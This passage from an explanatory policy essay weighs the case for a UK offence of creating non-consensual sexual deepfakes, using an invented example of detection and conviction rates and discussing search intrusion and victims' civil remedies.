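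The creation offence could be the most intrusive, because a search of the student's laptop also exposes private messages and perhaps the files of relatives who share it. A false accusation could subject an innocent student to the same search, so the police should have specific evidence, such as a copy of the picture or a message describing it, before they search.

### When a rarely enforced offence is worth having

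Suppose students make 1,000 fake pictures and post 100 of them. Police find suspects for 60 of the posted pictures and can prove who posted 45 of those. In the other 15 cases, several people had used the same account. In ten of those 15, the picture and the model that made it are on one suspect's laptop, so prosecutors can charge that suspect with creating the picture. Of the 900 unposted pictures, police find two while investigating something else.

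In this invented example, the creation offence raises convictions from 45 to as many as 57, and 10 of the 12 extra cases involve pictures that somebody had posted. The offence does little to deter students who keep their pictures private, since their chance of getting caught is one in 450, which makes the expected penalty from a £5,000 fine about £11. It is therefore useful mostly as an added or alternative charge in cases that are discovered in some other way.

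A creation offence can also help a victim who finds the picture before anyone posts it. For example, the classmate might borrow the student's laptop and see the file. If the classmate is an adult and creating the picture isn't an offence, the police might have to say that nobody has committed a crime yet. A creation offence allows them to investigate, and a court can take away the laptop after a conviction. A victim may prefer to sue, and Bailie notes that several countries have introduced civil remedies such as compensation. A criminal offence doesn't automatically give the victim a right to damages, so lawmakers who want victims to have that right should create it expressly.

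These benefits depend on the offence being narrow. Few people would defend making a sexual fake of someone without their consent, and a suspect can hardly claim to have made one by accident. The experiments on legitimacy give little reason to fear that seldom enforcing such a rule will weaken respect for other laws. An offence of keeping an unapproved general model would be much riskier, because police could charge many people who had harmed nobody and could choose which of them to pursue.

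The British government must publish a review of the creation offence's reasonable-excuse defence by early February 2028. It could usefully report at the same time how many defendants were charged with creation alone and how each case came to light. If many cases came from routine phone searches, that would be a reason to tighten the rules on searches, even if every conviction was sound.
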